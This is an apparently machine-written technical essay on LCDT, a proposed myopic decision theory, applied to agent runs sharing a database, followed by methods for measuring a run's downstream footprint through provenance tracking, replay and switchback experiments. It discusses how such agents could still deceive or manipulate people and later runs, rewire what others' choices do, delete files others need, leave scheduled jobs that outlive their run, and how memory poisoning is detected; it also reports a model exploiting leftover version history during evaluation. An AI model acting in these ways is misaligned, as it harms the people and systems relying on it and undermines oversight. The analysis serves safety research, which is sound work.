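LCDT sets no time limit. In variant B, run 1 rebuilds the table whether the script runs tonight or in ten years. "LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" acknowledges that an LCDT agent could start a paperclip factory expecting its future self to keep working on it. The agent cannot expect to influence its future self's decision, but the factory also affects the number of paperclips directly.

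Whether the agent starts the factory depends on its prior over its own later decisions. A commenter suggests that an agent will not begin any plan with several steps if it assumes it will do nothing after the current decision, but will take the first step if it assumes it will keep deciding in much the same way. An author agrees, and adds that he doesn't know where the prior should come from.

For the database, suppose run 1 can do the first half of the rebuild at a penalty of 0.1. A later run may do the second half, and the script benefits only if both halves are done. If f is the forecast probability that the later run does its half, starting has an expected benefit of 0.4f, so it is worthwhile when f is above 0.25. Now suppose the later run finishes the job exactly when it finds the first half done. Under LCDT, f then equals the prior probability that run 1 would start, so run 1 starts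 if and only if it already thought this more than 25% likely. The actual net gain from starting would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, whatever the prior.

Another commenter objects that "myopia" is a misleading name for a theory that permits this much planning, and an author suggests "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead. The objection is fair, because an agent that is myopic in the usual sense ignores the factory's later output. Holtman's short-horizon agent also ignores that output if it comes late enough, because the agent plans only N steps ahead, although it goes on acting indefinitely. LCDT has no time limit because its authors had no idea how to choose one. Too short a limit makes the agent incompetent, and too long a limit allows deception.

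### Does any influence survive the cuts?

In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a reader imagines an LCDT agent that can burn a person's kite. The agent expects the person to move the kite left or right, and it must still expect this after deciding to burn the kite, because it assumes it cannot affect the person's decision. One way to keep this expectation is to believe that burning the kite does nothing, but almost any action changes what some agent can do later, so an agent that reasoned this way would think it had no influence on anything. The alternative is an incoherent model in which the kite is almost certainly gone and the person is probably still flying it.

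LCDT does leave the agent some influence, because it cuts only the links that lead into decisions. If a script grades the report, run 1 still has a reason to write a good one. A defender of LCDT also points out that the agent can affect things downstream of other agents, as long as the influence does not pass through those agents.

The agent's planning model is incoherent, as charged, and the defender accepts this. He replies that the agent uses the model only to choose actions and learns separately. Holtman adds that such a model still produces a score for every action. He pictures the person miming with an invisible kite, and warns that the score may be garbage.

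A small change to the database example shows how far off the score can be. Suppose run 2 looks at the table's layout and writes a query to suit it, and a grading program then executes the query on the table. A suitable query earns 0.5 on the old table and 0.9 on the rebuilt one, while a query written for the wrong layout earns 0. The true totals are still 1.3 for the plain action and 1.6 for rebuilding. But LCDT holds the query fixed and lets the table change underneath it. If q is the prior probability of rebuilding, run 1 calculates

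plain: 0.8 + 0.5(1 − q)

rebuild: 0.7 + 0.9q

and rebuilds only if q is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With q = 0.1, it expects 1.25 from the plain action and 0.79 from rebuilding, because it imagines run 2 looking at the new table and usually writing a query for the old one.

The commenter who described the kite suggests adding a node for the options that other agents will have, routing all the action's effects through it, and treating it as part of a decision. This would make the model coherent, but the agent would predict that its attempt to burn the kite will fail and that many of its other actions will do almost nothing.

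In the query example, run 1 can also get around the cut. It can't expect to change which query run 2 writes, but it can change what that query returns. The same commenter describes an agent that expects somebody to press one of two buttons and swaps the wires so that each button does what the other used to do. An author replies that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so people could catch it in training. The commenter agrees that this often works, but warns that correcting every case people notice will leave the unnoticed ones in place. This problem is serious for shared state because other runs' commands act on files and tables that an agent can change.

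LCDT also permits great harm to other agents for a tiny gain. The commenter's example is an agent that deletes itself to free disk space because it assumes its future self will act the same way regardless. A run might also delete notes that later runs rely on. The defender considers this acceptable because the agent would do it openly in training, where its developers could correct it. But they can correct it only if the agent has the same incentive in training. If the test database has plenty of free space, they won't see what the agent does when the disk is nearly full.

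### Is a script or a model call a decision?

LCDT needs a causal model in which someone has labelled the decisions. Its authors say that its guarantees disappear without correct labels. If the model represents a person as a mechanism containing no agent, LCDT permits deceiving that person. One commenter expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to reason that, although it cannot influence agents, it can find inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that produce what it wants.

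LCDT's proposers hope that AI systems will learn the concept of an agent by themselves, as language models might from their training texts. They also suggest teaching the system to copy people's habit of seeing agents everywhere, which would err on the side of caution. Labelling agents is harder when the system imitates a person, because an accurate simulation of a person might itself count as an agent. The LCDT agent could not then reason properly about how to adjust its own simulation. The defender calls this a real concern.

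Kenton and colleagues offer a test: would the component adapt if its actions had different effects? Their procedure also checks that a component stops adapting once its output no longer affects anything, which shows that it was adapting for the sake of its effects. As with their thermostat, the answer depends on whether one includes the process that created the component:

| Component | Adapts by itself? | Adapts together with its creation process? |
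|---|---|---|
| Script with fixed rules | No | Yes, if its engineers would have written it differently |
| Scheduled job that tries two table layouts and keeps the faster one | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a frozen model | Generally not, unless its prompt describes the change | Yes, through training |

Neither way of applying the test works well for LCDT. If we test components by themselves, run 2's frozen model may not count as making a decision, in which case LCDT cuts no causal links in variant A and run 1 can plan to manipulate run 2. If we include the creation process, even the nightly script counts as a decision, and run 1 loses its reason to rebuild the table in variant B.

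A workable convention would be to label every person and every model call as a decision, and to label a script as one only if something could revise it in response to run 1's action before run 1's reward arrives. These labels reflect a choice about which influence to forbid and don't settle what counts as an agent. The convention would cut the link to the job that tests table layouts, although manipulating that job seems much less worrying than manipulating a person.

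Leaving a decision out of the graph causes mislabelling, just as leaving out a utility does. Kenton and colleagues note that their procedure then labels as decisions the variables that the missing decision directly affects. If an unrecorded model call helps to edit the shared table, the procedure may label the table as a decision, and run 1 will then plan as if it could not change the table. Holtman raises the related problem that one large node may represent both people and the objects around them. He suggests splitting such nodes, and thinks that even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation.

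When two agents share a utility, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent, and it might do the same for two runs with pooled rewards. This known fault matters less for LCDT, which cuts the links to later decisions whether they are the agent's own or another agent's.

### Editing the planning model in other places

Holtman separates the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers observations, from the planning world, the model in which it compares actions, which can deliberately differ from the learning world. In one example, people can update the agent's reward function through a terminal, and the current function counts paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips now, or make none and take over the terminal to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. If its planning world is accurate, it enters the new function. Holtman reroutes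 the arrows in the planning world's causal diagram so that the current function scores every future step. The agent then makes paperclips, because in its planning world entering a new function would only mean making 10 fewer.

A shared configuration file that defines how later runs are scored could work in the same way. The agent in run 1 would plan as if the file's current contents applied forever, so it would have no reason to rewrite them. It might still delete the file for another reason, such as to free disk space. Holtman notes that his agent could similarly dismantle the terminal for scrap metal, because the edit covers only the signal from the terminal and not its physical parts. He suggests giving the agent another source of the same materials that is easier to get. In run 1, this would mean providing enough free disk space that the agent gained nothing by deleting the file.

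In his comment on LCDT, Holtman suggests that it may sometimes be easier to cut the links that lead out of later decisions instead of those that lead in. A new node then supplies a forecast of each decision:

```
A1 ──→ table ──→ run 2's decision
forecast of run 2's decision ──→ R2
```

In variant A, the plain action still scores 0.1 higher. With the forecast, the designer doesn't have to average over run 1's possible actions, which can make the diagram huge when there are many later decisions. Like the policy baseline, the forecast can use anything known before run 1 acts.

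This version does not fix the query example, because the program would run the forecast query on the real table, and the query and the table might still not match. To prevent a mismatch, the designer would have to hold the table at its default as well, as a path-specific objective does. Holtman considers his own main designs more coherent than LCDT because they change only the software that the planning model attributes to the agent.

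Holtman also says his designs don't solve the problem of an agent building a second agent to help it, since stopping the first would not necessarily stop the second. In a shared database, run 1 could leave behind a scheduled job that keeps working after run 1 has stopped. LCDT may encourage run 1 to leave such jobs. If run 1 expects no credit for work that passes through run 2's decision, it can write a script that does the same work, and LCDT will count the result in full unless somebody has labelled the script as a decision.

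## Measuring a footprint in running systems

The probabilities in the database example have so far been given, but anyone who runs a real system has to estimate them, mainly through provenance tracking or replay. Provenance tracking records which run wrote each item and which runs read it, and a recorded read shows that run 1 could have influenced run 2. Replay estimates how much it actually did by restoring a snapshot, removing one write and rerunning what followed.

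### Recording writes and reads

Provenance tracking takes four steps:

1. Give every run an identifier and attach it to everything the run writes.
2. Log every read, with the identifier of the reader and the version of the item.
3. Mark each run that read the write in question.
4. Mark whatever those runs wrote afterwards, then repeat from step 3 for each newly marked write.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, built a system of this kind for scientific work. It extends W3C PROV, a web standard that links data to the activities that used or generated them and to the people or software responsible. The system records each model call as an activity linked to its prompt, its response and the tool that relied on it, so users can query which outputs are downstream of a given decision. The test case was a metal 3D printer whose agent makes a decision for each layer, based partly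 on its earlier decisions, so one mistake could spread through thousands of layers. Their evaluation, which they call preliminary, demonstrates such queries on this one workflow. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that evaluates the complete provenance chain.

The links that agents record are often incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) audited 400 entries that agents had written to persistent memory, each citing the history it came from. When the citations did not support an entry, a search of the wider history found support about 60% of the time. A graph built from the citations alone would miss those connections.

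### Too many marks, and too few

A run may ignore an item it reads, but step 4 still marks everything the run writes. Suppose three runs read run 1's table and each makes one write, three new runs read each of those writes, and so on. The first generation contains 3 marked writes, the second 9 and the fifth 3⁵ = 243, for a total of 363 over five generations. If a read changes what the reader writes only one time in three, and runs affect each other only through these reads, we should expect one affected write per generation, or five in all.

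Security researchers face the same problem in information-flow tracking, which labels data so that untrusted text cannot trigger a sensitive action unnoticed. The basic method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives each model response the labels of everything in the model's context. The paper notes that this may be "overly conservative" and describes an alternative that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone.

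*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool meant to keep only the links where a source influenced an agent's action. NeuroTaint stores labels alongside memory entries and recovers them when a later session retrieves the entry. When the agent takes a sensitive action, the tool checks whether the source's wording or meaning appears in that action. If it finds neither, it prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would have done the same with neutral text in place of the source, but it doesn't rerun the agent to test the prediction.

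Cai and colleagues tested the tool on 400 scenarios, half of which contained influence by design:

| Method | False alarms (of 200) | Missed influence (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 16 | 13 |
| FIDES, which relies mainly on labels and tool paths | 106 | 92 |

The audit ran after the agent had finished and took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. The results are good, but Cai and colleagues built both the tool and the benchmark, and the benchmark's labels reflect what each scenario was designed to do rather than a measured effect. The tool's recall was worst on Mem0, a library for persistent agent memory and the setting closest to shared state, where it missed 3 of 10 cases.

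Other tracking methods differ widely in how much they slow agents down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports substantial slowdowns from methods that run the model several times or replace data with trackable variables. *MemLineage* (2026) adds less than a millisecond per operation. It keeps labels across sessions and on entries that the agent derives from earlier ones, and it stopped every attack in three modelled workloads. However, it uses the labels only to decide whether to refuse a sensitive action, which is safe even when the labels are too broad. False marks matter more when measuring a footprint, because each one produces more marks downstream.

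Provenance also misses some influence. If run 1 deletes a backup that a later run needs, no read connects the two runs. A log can record the deletion, but finding out which runs it affected requires logging failed lookups too. Even that may not be enough, since a search that returns 90 records because 10 were deleted looks like an ordinary successful read. Run 1 can also slow run 2 by filling the disk, without giving it anything to read.

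Logs can also miss influence that passes through people. If an engineer reads run 1's report and then rewrites run 2's instructions, the log may record the edit but not the report that prompted it.

### Replaying with one write removed

To measure what the rebuilt table did for run 2, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Restore the shared state to the moment after run 1 stopped and before run 2 started.
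2. Make two branches, leaving the rebuilt table in one and putting the old table back in the other.
3. Run everything that followed in each branch, starting from the same requests.
4. Repeat both branches many times and compare the results.

This measures only run 1's influence through the table, since run 1's report is the same in both branches. To measure run 1's whole footprint, the experimenter would start from a snapshot taken before run 1 and replace run 1's action with the baseline.

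Suppose run 2 succeeds in 45 of 50 replays with the rebuilt table and in 25 of 50 without it. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and an approximate 95% interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.40 ± 0.16

or 0.24 to 0.56. The whole interval lies above a threshold of 0.2, so run 2's success belongs to the footprint at that threshold.

We would learn much less from a single pair of replays, because the model's output is random. If the true success rates were 0.9 and 0.5, the two replays would have the same result half the time, and 5% of the time only the one with the old table would succeed. Small effects would require far more replays, roughly 2,400 in each branch for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.50 to 0.54.

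Turning off deliberate randomness does not solve this. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that the output of hosted models varies even at a temperature of 0, which should always pick the most likely word, because the arithmetic depends on how the provider groups requests. A local model did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. But replaying with a fixed seed gives the result of only one set of random draws, and measuring the footprint by distribution requires the probabilities of the possible results.

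The interval also covers only the variation between replays of one snapshot. If that day's requests happened to suit the rebuilt table, more replays would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still describe an unusual day. A claim about rebuilding in general requires snapshots from many days.

### The placebo

Comparing the replays with what originally happened saves half the work, but it is misleading when an investigator starts from a failure. Suppose run 2 failed with the old table, where it succeeds half the time. If the investigator removes an irrelevant log entry and repeats the run once, it has an even chance of succeeding. If it does succeed, the investigator may wrongly conclude that the log entry caused the failure.

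In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this sort of recovery happens. Small models worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds and updating stock. When a run failed, the experimenters restored the state before a chosen step and let the same agent continue, five times with a corrected action and five times with its original one. They call the second set a placebo. Before intervening, they checked that every recorded observation was reproduced byte for byte.

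When the original action was replayed at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, although nothing had been corrected and the runs had been selected for failing reliably. Of 143 candidate runs, 103 were kept because their outcomes were stable under replay. The failures among them recovered only 3.5% of the time when restarted from their first irreversible action. The chance of recovery therefore depends on the starting point, so a placebo, which replays the original action uncorrected, has to restart from the same point as the intervention. Corrections from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63.

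*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies replay to reads. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned to the agent, keeps everything before that step as logged, and reruns the rest. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document. This attribution is safe only if the model would have behaved the same way again with the document still there, which a placebo rerun could check.

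*ConMem* (2026) tests the effect of a memory before anything has gone wrong. For each candidate memory, it writes three test requests, one to which the memory is relevant, one to which it is irrelevant and one for which it is risky, and compares the agent's responses with and without the memory. This could screen a write before other runs read it, but it estimates the effect on invented requests rather than on actual later runs.

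### Several writes with the same effect

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use replay to find poisoned entries in an agent's memory, which an attacker has planted through ordinary requests. After a harmful event, they remove one retrieved memory at a time and rerun the agent. A memory's influence is

harm in the observed event − harm in a replay without that memory

They score every memory against the same original store and delete the suspect memories only after all the scoring is done, so the order of removal does not affect the scores. The formula has no control for chance differences between attempts, so if a second attempt succeeds by luck, that success counts against whichever memory was missing.

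Replay alone reduced the attack's success rate from 50–83% to 28–48%, depending on the task and model. When Tan and colleagues also looked for memories that contradicted their neighbours, the rate fell to 0–10%. But the combined method failed in the question-answering task when a quarter of the entries were poisoned. Attacks still succeeded 40–70% of the time, close to the rate before any cleaning, because removing one entry left others that supported the same behaviour.

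This is the problem of redundant writers again. One way around it is to remove writes in combination. Shah uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. A write's Shapley value is the amount it contributes when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the writes. If two runs each install a table that would raise run 2's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, the first write added contributes 0.4 and the second contributes nothing, so each gets 0.2 on average. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

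Shah applied the method to steps within one run. In an artificial model where a failure required two bad steps, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45. The total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91. This confirms the calculation but is weak evidence about real databases, because Shah excludes real tools with side effects and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of writes.

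### What replay costs and what it cannot restore

Restoring the software is getting faster. *DeltaBox* takes an average of 1.86 milliseconds to restore files and process memory together. In the same tests, two systems based on virtual machines took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds, and copying the files and repeating every earlier action took 14.2 seconds. Restoring the software for the 100 replays in the table example would therefore take about a fifth of a second with *DeltaBox* and about 24 minutes with copying and repeating.

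Rerunning the agents takes much more computation. If 363 runs followed a write, as in the branching example, 50 replays with the write and 50 without it require 36,300 runs. *DriftGuard* (2026), which aims to detect faulty memories while an agent works, notes that replay methods estimate effects offline or after the event, which conflicts with the need for a fast response. A sensible compromise is to use provenance to choose which runs to repeat, and add by hand any that a deletion might have affected.

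Some later events cannot be replayed, because restoring a database does not reset outside services or people's memories. Recorded responses help only while the replayed run makes the same requests. With the old table restored, run 2 may send a service a new request, and the recording will contain no response to it.

In these cases an experimenter can randomly choose when or where run 1 rebuilds the table and observe what happens next. This captures influence that passes through services and people, but the experimenter sees only one version of each day, and the effects of different treatments can mix.

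### Runs that share state are not independent trials

Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one subject affects another's outcome, and carryover when an earlier treatment affects later outcomes. Runs that share a database can have both. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in the company's own testing, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left by previous trials. The guide recommends starting each trial from a clean environment, and warns that leftover files or exhausted resources can make trials fail together.

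Sharing state can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a run succeeds 90% of the time if the previous run tidied the table and 50% of the time if it didn't. Agent X always tidies the table for the next run, which lowers its own success rate by 10 points, and agent Y never tidies it.

| Design | X succeeds | Y succeeds | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| One database, X and Y alternate | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
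| One database, random order | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| A separate database for each agent | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |

When the agents alternate, Y always starts with the table X tidied, and X always starts with Y's mess. Randomizing the order removes that pattern, but it still measures only how tidying affects the run in which it happens. A company choosing which agent to use everywhere needs the last row, which also includes the benefit to the next run.

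### Copies, clusters and washout periods

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own copy of the database and keep that copy through a whole sequence of runs. Resetting the copy after every run would also prevent interference between the agents, but it would remove the carryover that makes X the better choice. If the copies share a cache or a message service, the agents can still affect each other.

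When runs have to share state, the experimenter can assign treatments by cluster, so that all the runs on one database use the same agent. The database then becomes the unit of analysis. Suppose 20 databases each host 50 runs. That makes 1,000 runs, but if results on the same database have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93

independent runs. An analysis that ignored the clusters would report far too narrow an interval.

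A company with only one production database can switch the whole system between agents at intervals. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes the same approach for a city, which practitioners treat as a single unit because its inhabitants affect one another. Switching the whole city deals with interference between people on the same day, but not with carryover from one period to the next. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that such experiments can produce many observations from relatively few independent treatment assignments.

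The usual remedy for carryover is a washout period. In drug trials where each patient takes two treatments in turn, researchers wait for the first drug to wear off before giving the second. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) distinguishes this passive washout from an active one, in which the new treatment starts at once but measurement waits until its effect has settled. Active washout suits an agent that a company cannot switch off. If X and Y take turns in blocks of ten runs, X averages 0.76 and Y 0.54, a difference of 0.22. Discarding the first run of each block gives the correct difference of 0.3.

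Hu and Wager (2022) show in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* that, with standard designs, carryover makes the error shrink only in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment. An experiment 1,000 times as long is then only 10 times as accurate, compared with about 32 times without carryover. Discarding the data from an initial stretch after each switch nearly restores the faster rate.

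Their result assumes that the effects of past events fade at a steady rate, which may not be true in a database. A drug can leave the body during an idle week, but a rebuilt table stays just as tidy unless other software adds records. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) makes a similar point about people, whose changed habits may outlast the treatment. For shared state, a washout often has to include resetting whatever the previous agent changed.

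The experimenter also has to know how long carryover lasts to choose the washout, but that duration is part of what measuring the footprint is supposed to reveal. "Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments" proposes a way to estimate it from data. For agents, this could show how many later runs an edit typically affects, but only within the period of the experiment. If run 1 breaks a month-end script, a two-week trial that stops before the end of the month will miss this effect.
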